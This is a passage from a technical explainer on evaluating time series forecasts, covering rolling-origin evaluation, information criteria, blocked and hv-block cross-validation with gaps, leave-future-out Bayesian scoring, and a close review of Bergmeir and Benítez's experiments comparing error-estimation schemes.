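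An expanding set suits short series because it discards no data. A sliding set helps if old data no longer resemble the present. In the previous section's example of a level that jumps from 100 to 120, a model that forecasts the average of its training data would forecast 104 from all 100 months but 120 from only the last 20. If the level had never changed, the shorter set would have made the forecasts only slightly worse. With noise of variance 1, estimating the average would add 0.05 to the expected squared error instead of 0.01. For a model with many coefficients, discarding four-fifths of the data would increase the error much more.

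The choice between a sliding and an expanding training set also depends on the model. Hewamalage and colleagues expect little difference for exponential smoothing, which gives the distant past almost no weight. They think a sliding set may benefit autoregressive learning methods, which give equal weight to rows from ten years ago and last month. Bergmeir and Benítez expect a practical advantage only when old values disturb the fit. If a series starts short and becomes long, an analyst can expand the training set to a certain length and then slide it.

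### Air travel, data streams and econometrics

According to Hewamalage and colleagues, Armstrong and Grohman gave one of the earliest descriptions of rolling-origin evaluation in *A Comparative Study of Methods for Long-Range Market Forecasting* (1972). They compared three methods of forecasting US air travel. Starting with data up to 1962, they forecast each year from 1963 to 1968. They then added the actual figure for 1963 and forecast the remaining five years, and continued in this way until they had added the 1967 figure and forecast only 1968. This gave 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 forecasts for each method.

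The first method extrapolated the growth rate of the latest ten years, which would now be called recalibrating on a sliding training set. The second was an econometric model based on prices, incomes and other causes of demand. Armstrong and Grohman updated its data but not its coefficients, and said that refitting would probably have made it slightly more accurate. The third was the published judgement of experts at the Federal Aviation Administration. The average errors were 5.8% for the econometric model, 19.3% for the extrapolation and 28.1% for the experts.

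These differences are large, but the evidence is weaker than the number of forecasts might suggest. The 21 forecasts cover only six years, and six of the forecasts are for 1968 alone, yet the significance tests treated all 21 as separate pairs. Armstrong and Grohman also built the econometric model after the years being forecast, though they fitted it to data that ended in 1962.

Later versions mostly changed how to combine the errors. In 1982, Hjorth proposed *forward validation*, which Bergmeir and Benítez describe as a weighted sum of one-step errors from a rolling-origin evaluation with recalibration. The weights depend on the origin and the number of parameters, to account for the early fits using little data. Hjorth also tried to estimate how much choosing the best-scoring model biases its score.

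The *accumulated prediction error*, which Ing (2007), in *Accumulated prediction errors, information criteria and optimal forecasting for autoregressive time series*, credits to Rissanen, is a plain sum. For an autoregression with k lags, it is

APE(k) = Σ (yᵢ₊₁ − ŷᵢ₊₁(k))²

where the sum runs over every origin i from the first at which the analyst can estimate the largest candidate model, and the analyst refits the model at each one. The rule is to choose the k with the smallest sum. Makridakis (1990), in *Sliding simulation*, chose a method separately for each horizon by its accuracy on values outside the training data. On 111 series from the M-Competition, a large forecasting contest, this approach beat the contest's best method by a wide margin.

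Researchers who study data streams call the procedure *prequential evaluation*, or "test then train". Each new value first tests the current model and then becomes training data. Researchers can therefore monitor the errors continuously, and a sudden rise can indicate that the process has changed. With an expanding set, however, the running average tends to overstate the current error, because it still includes errors from when the model had very little training data. The usual remedies are a sliding window or a *fading factor*, which gradually gives older instances less weight. Hewamalage and colleagues cite an empirical comparison in which the sliding window worked best.

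Econometricians developed their own names. West and McCracken (1995), in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*, define three schemes for a first training set of R values:

| Econometric name | Training data at origin t | Equivalent in Tashman's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive | 1 to t | Recalibrating, expanding set |
| Rolling | t − R + 1 to t | Recalibrating, sliding set |
| Fixed | 1 to R | Updating |

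The econometricians' *fixed* scheme is easy to confuse with fixed-origin evaluation. The fixed scheme keeps the same coefficients as the origin moves, whereas fixed-origin evaluation has only one origin.

The choice between these schemes also affects significance tests, such as a simple test of whether a model's forecast errors average zero. The usual formula for the variance of that average ignores the error in the estimated coefficients. For certain linear models, West and McCracken show that the recursive scheme needs no correction in large samples, but that under the fixed scheme the true variance is 1 + P/R times the usual figure, where P is the number of forecasts and R is the number of training values. With 60 training values and 60 one-step forecasts, the variance doubles because any error in the coefficients from the single fit affects all 60 forecasts.

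### What the procedure costs

Like other forms of cross-validation, a rolling-origin test tends to overstate the final model's error, and the early fits, which have the least data, contribute most to this. Ing's results make it possible to put rough numbers on this for an autoregression. Estimating k coefficients from i values adds about kσ²/i to the expected squared error, where σ² is the noise variance. The analyst who recalibrates on an expanding set averages this quantity over all the origins. If the first origin is a fraction δ of the way through a long series, the average is about

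ln(1/δ) / (1 − δ)

times the amount for the final model. For the monthly series and a model with four coefficients, the added error as a share of the noise variance is:

| First origin | Average in the test | Final model |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.5% | 3.3% |
| 60 | 4.6% | 3.3% |
| 108 | 3.5% | 3.3% |

An overstatement of about one percentage point is harmless for most purposes. But the formula applies to large samples and simple models, and the overstatement can be far larger for flexible models. For example, an autoregression with 24 lags and a constant has 25 coefficients, with only 36 rows to estimate them from at origin 60, compared with 96 at origin 120.

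A later first origin reduces this bias but leaves fewer values for testing. In the example, the first 60 months are never used for testing. If the only recession falls in those months, the score doesn't measure how well the model forecasts in a recession.

Recalibrating also takes more computing time than updating. With 49 origins, it requires 49 fits, or 490 to compare ten settings of the same model. That is trivial for exponential smoothing, but a network that takes an hour to train would need about 20 days, compared with ten hours for updating.

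### The dispute over wasted data

Some econometricians object that an analyst who wants to choose between models shouldn't hold data back at all. The alternative is to fit every model to the whole series and correct for the fact that larger models fit past data better. An *information criterion* does this by adding a penalty for each coefficient. Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, writes the two best-known criteria for a linear regression with normally distributed errors as multiples of the mean squared error within the training data. With T observations and k coefficients, they are

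- Akaike's criterion (AIC) = e^(2k/T) × MSE
- the Bayesian criterion (BIC) = T^(k/T) × MSE

and the analyst picks the model with the smallest value. With 120 observations, a fifth lag has to reduce the in-sample error by about 1.7% to satisfy AIC and by about 3.9% to satisfy BIC. No test set is necessary, and each model needs only one fit.

Diebold examines several standard ways of comparing models and finds that the optimal procedure always uses the full sample. According to Bergmeir and Benítez, Inoue and Kilian had already shown that information criteria do better than a test on the end of the series in large samples. Diebold adds that holding data back doesn't protect against a determined search for a good result, since the analyst can also try different split points.

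Diebold concedes that choosing a model by its rolling one-step errors is *consistent*, meaning that if the true model is among the candidates, the chance of choosing it approaches one as the data grow. BIC is also consistent and is easier to calculate. Diebold values *efficiency* more, because the true model is surely never among the candidates. An efficient rule eventually forecasts about as well as the best candidate, even if all of them are wrong.

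Ing's analysis is kinder to the rolling-origin method on this point, and it also shows why the first origin deserves care. In large samples, choosing the lag order by accumulated one-step errors is equivalent to using an information criterion with a penalty of

1 + ln(1/δ) / (1 − δ)

per coefficient. On the same scale, AIC has a penalty of 2 and BIC one of ln T, which is 4.8 for 120 observations. Starting halfway through the series gives a penalty of about 2.4. Starting a tenth of the way through gives 3.6, and as the start moves towards the end, the penalty falls to 2 and the method behaves like AIC. It can therefore be efficient if the first origin is late enough. But if the true process has a finite number of lags, a late start may keep choosing too many, as AIC does. No single first origin is best for every process.

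For small linear models, this mostly supports Diebold, since the analyst does a lot of extra work to apply a penalty that one fit could have provided. His argument doesn't apply well to learned models. Information criteria need a parameter count, which Hewamalage and colleagues note is a poor measure of a machine-learning model's complexity. For a network with 10,000 weights and 120 observations, the AIC multiplier would be about e^167, which is useless for judging the network's accuracy. The criteria also require likelihoods calculated in the same way from the same data, so they can't compare exponential smoothing with ARIMA, or a model of the raw series with a model of its differences. A rolling-origin test can make these comparisons because it needs only forecasts.

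Even when a model has a usable information criterion, the standard formulas may not suit the forecaster's purpose. Minimising AIC is asymptotically equivalent to minimising the squared error one step ahead, but the forecaster may need the best model twelve steps ahead. The formulas also rest on assumptions about the errors, such as constant variance. Ahrens, Hansen and Schaffer (2019), in *lassopack*, acknowledge that information criteria need much less computation, but judge that cross-validation adapts better when such assumptions fail.

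Diebold's objection also applies only to models, not to forecasts. Survey forecasts, market prices, expert judgement and a supplier's secret algorithm have no full-sample fit to correct. The aviation experts in Armstrong and Grohman's study, for example, could be assessed only by comparing their forecasts with what happened. Diebold and Mariano designed their widely used test for forecasts like these. It averages the per-period difference between two forecasters' losses and divides that average by its standard error. If the two forecasters are equally accurate and the differences are stationary, the result approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples. The standard error has to allow for autocorrelation because, for instance, twelve-step forecasts made in neighbouring months share eleven months of surprises.

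Diebold also considers rolling forecasts useful for finding out when one model beats another, and mentions work by Rapach and co-authors arguing that stock returns were predictable in recessions but not in expansions. Such a comparison needs the figures that were available at each forecast origin. Statistical agencies revise most macroeconomic series, often years later, so an analyst who downloads the latest version of national output gives a model at origin 60 numbers that nobody had then. Diebold notes that studies that compare models this way rarely use the original figures.

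## How do blocks and gaps change cross-validation?

Unlike a rolling-origin test, cross-validation tests on every row and always trains on most of the others. However, random folds put training rows right beside test rows. To separate them, an analyst can test on an unbroken *block* of rows, so only the rows near its edges are close to training rows. The analyst can also drop the rows next to the test set from the training data, which leaves a *gap*.

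### Four schemes

Suppose an embedded table has N rows in time order, and g is the number of rows dropped on each side of a test row or block. (The h in *h-block* and *hv-block* stands for this gap, not the forecast horizon.) In the K-fold schemes, each test set has m = N/K rows.

| Scheme | Test rows | Training rows | Fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked K-fold | (k − 1)m + 1 to km, for k = 1 to K | All other rows | K |
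| h-block | i | 1 to i − g − 1 and i + g + 1 to N | N |
| hv-block | i − v to i + v | 1 to i − v − g − 1 and i + v + g + 1 to N | N − 2v |
| Non-dependent K-fold | A random set of m rows | Every row more than g steps from all the test rows | K |

In the nine-row table from the first section, blocked cross-validation with K = 3 tests rows 1–3, then 4–6, then 7–9. With a gap of four, h-block cross-validation can't test row 5, because the other eight rows all lie within four steps of it.

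Snijders used blocked cross-validation in 1988 to evaluate basic linear forecasting methods. According to Bergmeir and Benítez, the comparison with last-block evaluation did not clearly favor either method, so Snijders recommended the last block, which needs only one fit. Burman, Chow and Nolan introduced h-block cross-validation in 1994 and added a correction to the score. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* reports that this correction is important when the gap is a sizeable share of the series. In *Consistent cross-validatory model-selection for dependent data*, Racine (2000) introduced hv-block cross-validation, which replaces the single test row with a block of 2v + 1 rows.

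"Modified cross-validation" can mean either leave-one-out or random folds, each with a gap. *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models* uses "hv-blocked" for K separate blocks with a gap around each, which takes much less computation than Racine's version. With 200 rows and v = 20, Racine's version needs 160 fits, and its test blocks overlap heavily. It tests a row in the middle of the series 41 times but the first and last rows only once, so the most recent data have the least influence on the score.

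### How wide should the gap be?

With p lags, row i of the table contains the values from yᵢ to yᵢ₊ₚ. Two rows therefore share a value if they are at most p steps apart, and a gap of p rows removes all overlap. If each row has H target columns, the gap must be p + H − 1 rows.

The number of lags in a model can underestimate the gap needed to remove dependence. Bergmeir and Benítez suggest using it as a guide, reasoning that an analyst who has included every lag with a relevant correlation has also found how far the dependence extends. But a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.9 needs only one lag, and the correlation between its values doesn't fall below 0.05 until they are 29 steps apart. A gap of one row removes the shared values but leaves most of the dependence.

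Theorists have disagreed about how the gap should grow with the series. *hv-Block Cross Validation is not a BIBD* (Zheng, 2019) notes that Burman, Chow and Nolan required the gap to be a fixed share of the data, while others let it become negligible relative to the series length. A fixed share is the cautious choice when the length of the dependence is unknown, but a 10% gap in a 200-row table removes 20 rows on each side of the validation block.

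For a model that can use values on both sides of the test point, the analyst can instead choose the gap to make the test about as hard as a real forecast. In the first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.9 and variance 1, the best estimate of a hidden value from known values d steps away on both sides has an expected squared error of

(1 − 0.9²ᵈ) / (1 + 0.9²ᵈ)

With no gap, d = 1 and the error is 0.105, as in the earlier example. Dropping one value on each side raises it to 0.208, close to the true one-step forecasting error of 0.19. Dropping six raises it to 0.63, close to the five-step forecasting error of 0.65. *Leave-group-out cross-validation for latent Gaussian models* (2022) applies a similar idea to 2,000 simulated observations from a process with the same coefficient. Leaving out a suitable group of values around each test point measured forecasting performance one to ten steps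 ahead, which leave-one-out could not do. According to the paper, its rule for converting a horizon into a group applies only to that model.

In finance, the terms for gaps are *purging* and *embargo*. López de Prado's *The 7 Reasons Most Machine Learning Funds Fail* (2017) lists "cross-validation leakage" among seven common errors. His textbook chapter *Cross-Validation in Finance* (2018) sets out to explain why standard cross-validation fails on financial data, and offers purging and an embargo as remedies. According to pymlfinance's software guide, also titled *Cross-Validation in Finance*, purging removes training rows whose targets overlap in time with the test set, and an embargo also removes the rows immediately after the test set.

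Suppose each target is the return over the next ten days and the test block covers days 101 to 140. The targets for days 92 and 101 both include the return on day 102, so purging removes days 92 to 100 from the training data. For the same reason, it removes days 141 to 149. A five-day embargo would also remove days 150 to 154, because their inputs may still describe what happened during the test period. Purging leaves gaps whose width depends on the target, and an embargo widens the one after the block.

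### What a gap costs

The cost of a gap depends mainly on whether the test rows are together or scattered. Take 200 rows, five folds, four lags and a gap of four. A random fold tests 40 rows and leaves 160 for training. If the analyst also deletes every row within four steps of a test row, a row stays in the training set only if it and its eight nearest neighbours are all outside the test set. Each has about an 80% chance of this, so the share that remains is roughly

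0.8⁹ ≈ 0.134

or about 27 rows out of 200. These rows also come in about five short clusters, because only an unusually long run without a test row leaves any.

When the test rows form a block, the same gap removes eight training rows if the block is in the middle of the series and four if it is at either end, leaving 152 or 156. Even without a gap, only eight test rows in a block of 40 share values with any training row, whereas nearly every test row does under random folds.

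The large-sample formula from the previous section gives a rough estimate of how these losses affect the score. A model with four lags and a constant has five coefficients, so estimating them from n rows adds about 5/n times the noise variance to the expected squared error.

| Training data | Rows | Added error |
|---|---|---|
| Final model | 200 | 2.5% |
| Five folds, no gap | 160 | 3.1% |
| Five blocks, gap of four | 152 to 156 | 3.2% to 3.3% |
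| Five random folds, gap of four | about 27 | 19% |

The gap removes few training rows with blocks, but with random folds it could easily remove so many that the score goes from too low to too high. *Evaluating Time Series Forecasting Models* similarly warns that removing many rows can make a model underfit. With random folds, the number of rows removed also grows quickly with the context length. With twelve lags and a gap of twelve, a random fold would leave 0.8²⁵ of the 200 rows for training, which is less than one row, whereas blocks would still leave at least 136.

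Using more folds leaves more rows for training. Ten random folds with a gap of four leave about 77 of the 200 rows, and leave-one-out leaves at least 191. But leave-one-out needs 200 fits, and it has a weakness that led Racine to use blocks.

### Racine's case for larger test sets

That weakness is a lack of consistency, as the statistician Jun Shao proved in 1993 for the choice of variables in a linear regression. Leave-one-out eventually includes every variable that belongs in the model, but the chance that it also includes unnecessary ones does not vanish. *A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* reports a later result by Shao that explains why. In large samples, cross-validation with n_t training rows out of n acts like an information criterion with a penalty of

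1 + n/n_t

per coefficient, on the scale where AIC has a penalty of 2 and BIC one of ln n. Leave-one-out trains on almost all the rows, so its penalty is about 2. Five folds raise it only to 2.25. To match BIC with 200 rows, the analyst would have to train on about 47 rows and test on the other 153.

Racine found that h-block cross-validation is also inconsistent, because it still tests one row at a time. For hv-block cross-validation to be consistent, the test block has to grow until it is far larger than the training set. For example, with 200 rows, v = 75 and a gap of four rows on each side, a central block would test 151 rows and leave 41 for training. Ordinary five-fold blocks would test 40 rows and train on the other 160.

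Racine claimed that hv-block cross-validation is consistent for general stationary data. The argument relies on Shao's proof, which requires a *balanced incomplete block design*, where every pair of rows appears together in the same number of test sets. Zheng showed that hv-block cross-validation doesn't have this property. With ten rows and v = 2, for example, the two middle rows appear together in four test sets, while the first and last rows never do. Zheng concluded in 2019 that whether the method is consistent for such data remained an open question. Of the 64 later papers citing Racine that Zheng checked, ten repeated the mistake and none of the others pointed it out.

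Racine's simulations don't depend on the proof. Bergmeir and Benítez report that hv-block cross-validation chose the correct model more often than blocks without a gap when the series had more than 500 values, and that its probability of choosing correctly was 10% higher with 5,000 values. This advantage is modest, and few business or economic series are that long, since even 500 monthly values take more than 40 years to collect. The experiments measured only how often each scheme chose the correct model, not forecast errors.

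### The true model and the best forecaster

A forecaster may do better with a simpler model than with the true one. Suppose a series follows a second-order autoregression whose second coefficient is only 0.05. Leaving out the second lag raises the one-step squared error by about 0.25% of the noise variance, while estimating its coefficient from 100 rows raises the error by about 1%. The one-lag model therefore forecasts better on average until there are about 400 rows.

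Bergmeir and Benítez object to Racine's criterion because, like Diebold, they doubt that the candidates usually include a true model. They also cite work by Kunst showing that the model that generated the data does not always forecast best. An analyst who wants to identify the true model should put most of the data in the test set, which makes it easier to see how unnecessary coefficients worsen forecasts. But training sets close to the full length are usually better for producing a good forecast or a realistic estimate of its error. Racine's results are therefore a weak reason for a forecaster to use very large test blocks. The case for a gap is separate because it rests on the dependence between training and test rows.

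### Training on later data

When the test block is in the middle of the series, the model trains partly on data from after it. A forecaster could never do this, but it is mostly harmless if the series is stationary. The relation between past values and the next one is then the same throughout the series, so later rows are as good as earlier ones for learning the coefficients. The rows immediately after the block contain its last values as inputs, so the gap extends in both directions.

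If the series is not stationary, training on data from after the test block can give the model information about changes that a forecaster would not have known about. In a series with a steady upward trend, for example, the level of a middle block lies between the levels of the training data on either side, while future levels will be higher than all of them.

The earlier example, in which the level jumps from 100 to 120 for the last 20 of 100 months, shows how much this can distort a score. With five blocks of 20 months, each of the first four tests has a training average of 105 and a mean squared error of about 26. The fifth is the last-block test from before, with an error of about 401. The overall score is 101, compared with 65 for random folds and a future error of about 257. One advantage of blocks here is that their scores in time order (26, 26, 26, 26, 401) make the shift obvious,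 while random folds would all have similar scores.

*A survey of cross-validation procedures for model selection* concludes that the only reasonable approach for non-stationary series in general is to fit the model to the first part and then forecast each later value from everything before it. Bergmeir and Benítez are less convinced that the test data should come only from the end of the series. They argue that the future may differ from the last block too, and that if the latest data are the most relevant, the analyst should give them more weight when fitting the model, not only when testing it. Their own recommendation of blocked cross-validation assumes stationarity, which they suggest testing for first.

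Blocks are also more likely than random folds to leave part of a seasonal cycle out of the training data, like the missing Sundays in the earlier example. Otto, Fassò and Maranzano (2024), in *A review of regularised estimation methods and cross-validation in spatiotemporal statistics*, describe training a model on the peaks of a seasonal series and testing it on the troughs. Splitting one year of daily data into four blocks would cause a similar problem, since each test block would be a season missing from the training data. The analyst can avoid this by making sure the training data around each test block still cover the whole seasonal cycle.

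### Leave-future-out cross-validation

Bayesian statisticians face the same choice between using and excluding later data. A Bayesian model gives a probability distribution for each future value instead of a single forecast, and a common score is the logarithm of the probability density that it gave to the value that occurred. Higher scores are better. Bürkner, Gabry and Vehtari (2019), in *Approximate leave-future-out cross-validation for Bayesian time series models*, argue that leave-one-out is too optimistic for forecasting because values after the test point influence the prediction. Their alternative, *leave-future-out* cross-validation, adds up

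log p(yₒ₊₁, …, yₒ₊ₕ | y₁, …, yₒ)

over the forecast origins o, where h is the horizon. This is a rolling-origin evaluation with an expanding training set, a stride of one and recalibration at every origin.

Recalibration takes a lot of computation because fitting a Bayesian model usually means drawing thousands of parameter values by simulation. Bürkner and colleagues reduce the number of fits by reusing the draws. When the origin moves forward, they weight each draw in proportion to the density it assigned to the observations since the last fit, so parameter values that predicted the new data well count for more. After a while, a few draws may have nearly all the weight, which makes the approximation unreliable. They therefore monitor the largest weights and refit the model only when a diagnostic passes a threshold.

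The documentation for Stan, a language for Bayesian modelling, compares the exact method with the approximation on 98 annual water levels of Lake Huron, using an autoregression with four lags and a first origin at year 20. The exact method needs 78 fits and gives a score of −92.3, while the approximation gives −92.4 with only two fits. The approximation is less accurate at four steps ahead, where it gives −409.1 against an exact score of −405.5.

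Leave-one-out gives −88.7 for the same 78 one-step predictions. Its average density per prediction is about 5% higher than that of leave-future-out, which is the direction Bürkner and colleagues predict. Part of this difference comes from training-set size rather than information from the future. Leave-one-out trains on almost the whole series every time, while the leave-future-out models train on as few as 20 values.

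### Choosing outside regressors

That penalty matters most when the analyst is choosing between models. Cooper, Simpson and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-validatory model selection for Bayesian autoregressions with exogenous regressors*, simulated series that depend on their own last two values and on two outside variables. Neither candidate model was fully correct. Both had one lag, but one also included an outside variable, which made it closer to the truth. That variable had a fairly small effect in the harder version of the experiment.

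With 100 observations, leave-future-out chose the worse model substantially more often than the schemes that also trained on later data. Cooper and colleagues attribute this to its smaller training sets and doubt that the best design would exclude all later observations. In hv-block cross-validation, the rate of wrong choices was U-shaped as the gap or test block grew. Large gaps and blocks increased errors because they left less data for training, while blocks that were too small did not capture how the series moves from one value to the next.

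The method of scoring a block made the largest difference. *Pointwise* scoring judges each value in the block separately, while *joint* scoring judges the whole block as one outcome. Suppose a model predicts two neighbouring values, each with mean 0 and variance 1, with a correlation of 0.9. The outcomes (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same pointwise score, but the joint density of (1, −1) is about 13,000 times lower. When the simulated values had no autocorrelation, both kinds of scoring worked about equally well. With the strongest autocorrelation, pointwise scoring selected the worse model almost every time in the harder version, while joint scoring was hardly affected.

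Ordinary one-step tests can still be suitable for autocorrelated data. The joint density of a block is the product of one-step densities, each conditional on the earlier values in the block. Testing on an embedded table is nearly equivalent, because every test row contains the actual preceding values as inputs. The warning applies more to predicting a whole block at once and then scoring its values separately.

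The experiment also favours training on later data, because all the simulated series were stationary. In the detailed comparison of schemes, Cooper and colleagues also fixed the autoregressive coefficients and the noise variance, so the models had to learn only the effects of the outside variables. Their evidence is about model selection, and they do not claim that schemes using later data give nearly unbiased estimates of forecast accuracy.

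## What did Bergmeir's experiments with blocked cross-validation find?

Bergmeir and Benítez tested how close each scheme's error estimate comes to a model's later forecasting error. They had noticed that machine-learning researchers often used random cross-validation on time series with little attention to the dependence between rows. They wanted to know whether this dependence makes random folds understate the error in practice, whether taking the test data from the end of the series matters, and whether testing on every row gives a more reliable estimate.

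### Series, models and schemes

The experiment used 109 series in three sets:

| Set | Series | Origin | Lags in the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, short lags | 40 | Simulation | 1 to 5 |
| Synthetic, long lags | 40 | Simulation | 10 to 30 |
| Real | 29 | Two forecasting competitions | 4 |

The synthetic series came from four kinds of process: autoregressions, moving averages (in which each value is a weighted sum of recent noise terms), combinations of the two, and non-linear autoregressions. The real set included weekly figures from the oil industry, daily traffic through tunnels, hourly delays at airports and on metro systems, and measurements of a laser. One of the 29 series in the real set was computer-generated. Bergmeir and Benítez left out every real series that failed a test for stationarity.

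They fitted four methods to each series. The two linear methods were an ordinary autoregression and lasso regression, which shrinks its coefficients and sets some of them to zero. The other two, support vector regression and a small neural network, can learn non-linear relations. The autoregression had no settings to choose, but the lasso had 4 candidate settings, the neural network 9 and support vector regression 20.

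Bergmeir and Benítez held out the final 20% of each series as the unknown future. In a series of 1,000 values, this left about 800 for choosing and testing models. For each method, a scheme estimated the error of every candidate setting from those values and chose the setting with the lowest estimate. They then compared that estimate with the chosen model's error on the held-out part. All forecasts were one step ahead, and the models received new values as inputs but were never refitted.

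They compared six schemes:

- random five-fold cross-validation
- blocked five-fold cross-validation
- random five-fold cross-validation without the training rows that depend on test rows
- a test on the last of the five blocks only
- a test on the second block only
- a test on a single random fold

The two single-block tests differ only in where the block sits in the series, so comparing them shows whether testing on the end of the series gives different results. Comparing one random fold with all five shows how much the number of tests affects the results.

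Removing all the dependent rows was possible only with few lags. By the calculation in the previous section, five lags leave about 70 of the 800 rows for training, and ten lags leave about seven. Bergmeir and Benítez therefore didn't use this scheme on the synthetic series with long lags.

### The ratio of actual to estimated error

Their yardstick was the ratio

Q = error on the hidden part / estimated error

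If a scheme estimates an error of 10 and the model's error on the hidden part is 11, the ratio is 1.1, and the estimate was too optimistic. Each scheme has 160 ratios in each synthetic set (four methods on 40 series) and 116 on the real data (four methods on 29 series).

The median of these ratios measures bias. If random folds regularly understated the error, most of their ratios would be above 1, and so would the median. A few extreme series would hardly affect the median. The spread of the ratios measures reliability, which matters because a forecaster usually has one series and gets one estimate. A scheme whose ratios range evenly from 0.5 to 1.5 has no bias, but its estimate for any one series could be badly wrong.

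The hidden part is only a sample of the future, so even a perfect estimate would not always give a ratio of 1. If the forecast errors are independent and normally distributed, an RMSE calculated from the 200 hidden values has a standard error of about 5%. The standard error of the estimate is about 5.6% if it comes from a last block of 160 values, and 2.5% if it comes from all 800. With both sources of noise, the ratio has a standard deviation of about 7.5% for the last block and 5.6% for cross-validation. Cross-validation therefore reduces the spread of the ratios by only a quarter, even though it more than halves the noise in the estimate.

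The two biases from the first section also affect every scheme. Choosing the best of up to 20 settings lowers the estimate and training on only four-fifths of the rows raises it, so a median close to 1 could partly reflect the two biases cancelling out. Comparing medians between schemes is more informative about the effect of the split.

Bergmeir and Benítez calculated the ratio for four measures of error. Besides RMSE, they used:

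- relative MAE, the model's MAE divided by the naive forecast's MAE on the same test values
- median percentage error, the median size of the errors as a percentage of the actual values
- median relative error, the median after dividing each absolute error by the naive forecast's absolute error for the same value

### Little difference in bias

These are the median ratios minus 1, so a positive figure means that the scheme underestimated the later error:

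| Set | Measure | Random | Blocked | Last block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, short lags | Relative MAE | −0.067 | −0.062 | −0.069 |
| | Median percentage error | −0.012 | −0.002 | 0.020 |
| | Median relative error | −0.060 | −0.060 | −0.059 |
| | RMSE | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.006 |
| Synthetic, long lags | Relative MAE | −0.072 | −0.075 | −0.098 |
| | Median percentage error | −0.071 | −0.070 | −0.039 |
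| | Median relative error | −0.074 | −0.081 | −0.059 |
| | RMSE | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.017 |
| Real | Relative MAE | 0.022 | 0.003 | 0.005 |
| | Median percentage error | −0.028 | −0.033 | −0.012 |
| | Median relative error | 0.065 | 0.041 | 0.060 |
| | RMSE | 0.061 | 0.046 | 0.060 |

For example, on the real series with relative MAE, the median ratio was off by 0.022 for random folds, 0.003 for blocks and 0.005 for the last block. The last block came closest to zero in six of the twelve rows, blocks in five and random folds in one, but the differences were never much more than 0.03.

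The choice of error measure made a larger difference. On the synthetic series with long lags, random folds overstated the median relative error by about 7% and understated the RMSE by about 2%. The other two schemes showed the same pattern, so how each scheme splits the rows can't explain the difference between the measures.

If leakage made random folds too optimistic, their medians should be higher than those of blocks. In the synthetic sets, they were higher in two rows, lower in five and equal in one. On the real series, they were higher for all four measures, by 0.005 to 0.024. This is the direction theory predicts, and the models for the real series were the most likely to have the wrong number of lags and therefore correlated errors. The evidence is weak because the differences are small and all four measures come from the same forecasts.

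Bergmeir and Benítez also tested whether the median ratios of all the schemes in a set were equal. They found differences with p < 0.001 in every case except RMSE on the real series, where p was 0.126. They gave these results little weight because a large enough sample can make even a trivial difference significant.

Testing on the second block gave much the same results as testing on the last one. Bergmeir and Benítez were not surprised, because they had used only stationary series.

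### More reliable estimates from more test data

The plots of the ratios showed a clearer difference in spread, with the ratios generally varying more for the three schemes that used a single test set than for the three that used five. Testing on one random fold also gave scattered results, so the smaller spread seems to come from testing on more data rather than from how the test rows are arranged.

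To check these differences, Bergmeir and Benítez used the Fligner–Killeen test, which tests whether groups have the same spread. A small p-value means that so large a difference would be unlikely if the true spreads were equal. These are the results for pairs of schemes:

| Set | Measure | Random and last block | Blocked and last block | Random and blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, short lags | Relative MAE | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
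| | Median percentage error | 0.018 | 0.004 | 0.444 |
| | Median relative error | 0.020 | 0.007 | 0.701 |
| | RMSE | 0.448 | 0.508 | 0.707 |
| Synthetic, long lags | Relative MAE | 0.119 | 0.087 | 0.849 |
| | Median percentage error | 0.943 | 0.424 | 0.529 |
| | Median relative error | 0.346 | 0.369 | 0.983 |
| | RMSE | 0.230 | 0.047 | 0.433 |
| Real | Relative MAE | 0.115 | 0.050 | 0.618 |
| | Median percentage error | 0.007 | 0.013 | 0.784 |
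| | Median relative error | 0.256 | 0.163 | 0.737 |
| | RMSE | 0.028 | 0.008 | 0.644 |

(A value of 0.000 means less than 0.0005.)

The difference between blocks and the last block was significant at the 5% level in six of the twelve rows and borderline in a seventh. On the synthetic series with short lags, it was significant for every measure except RMSE. On those with long lags, it was barely significant for RMSE and not significant for the other measures. Random folds differed significantly from the last block in five rows but never from blocks.

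These p-values are only rough guides. Bergmeir and Benítez did not correct them for making 36 comparisons, and under a strict correction only the one reported as 0.000 would remain significant. The test also treats the ratios as independent, although each series supplies four that depend on the same hidden stretch. The best evidence that cross-validation is more reliable is that the plots match what one would expect from testing on five times as much data.

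### Why they recommended blocks

Bergmeir and Benítez concluded that "no practical problems with standard cross-validation could be found". They still recommended blocked cross-validation, together with a check for stationarity, and suggested making it the standard procedure.

Their experiment supports choosing cross-validation over a single test on the last block, but it gives almost no reason to prefer blocks to random folds. They preferred blocks on theoretical grounds, because blocks use all the data, as random folds do, but largely avoid the dependence between training and test rows. Random folds with the dependent rows removed also gave reliable estimates, but they weren't usable with many lags.

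Choosing blocks is a reasonable precaution because they offer more protection when the model isn't good. If they perform as well as random folds when the model is good, a forecaster loses little by using them. But the experiment did not measure that protection, because it was not designed to make random folds fail.

The synthetic series were a fairly mild test. For a first-order autoregression, Bergmeir and Benítez drew a random number r with an absolute value between 1.1 and either 5 or 10, and used 1/r as the coefficient. The coefficient's size was therefore at most about 0.91, with a median of only about 0.33 or 0.18, depending on the upper limit. Series with more lags combined several such numbers, which made strong dependence more likely. But r was always a real number, so the series could not have the slow, irregular cycles that some autoregressions produce.

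The models also used the correct number of lags for each synthetic series. For a true autoregression, this leaves nearly uncorrelated errors, the case the 2018 theorem later covered. A moving-average series is harder to model because no finite number of lags describes it exactly.

Bergmeir and Benítez stated two further limits. They used only stationary series, reasoning that results for any non-stationary series would probably apply only to that series. They also never refitted the models, so they could not include forward validation or the accumulated prediction error. The comparison therefore does not show whether blocks are better than a rolling-origin test with recalibration. It also does not cover forecasts more than one step ahead, where the earlier calculations suggest that leakage can be much worse.

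The experiment is also about error estimation, although Bergmeir and Benítez call the schemes "model selection procedures". The schemes sometimes selected different models. On the laser series, with median percentage error as the measure, random folds selected a neural network with three hidden units, blocks selected one with five and the last block selected one with nine. The penalties on large weights also differed. The ratio compares each estimate with the later error of the model the scheme selected, so we can't use it to tell which of these networks forecast best.

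### Forecasting the direction of change

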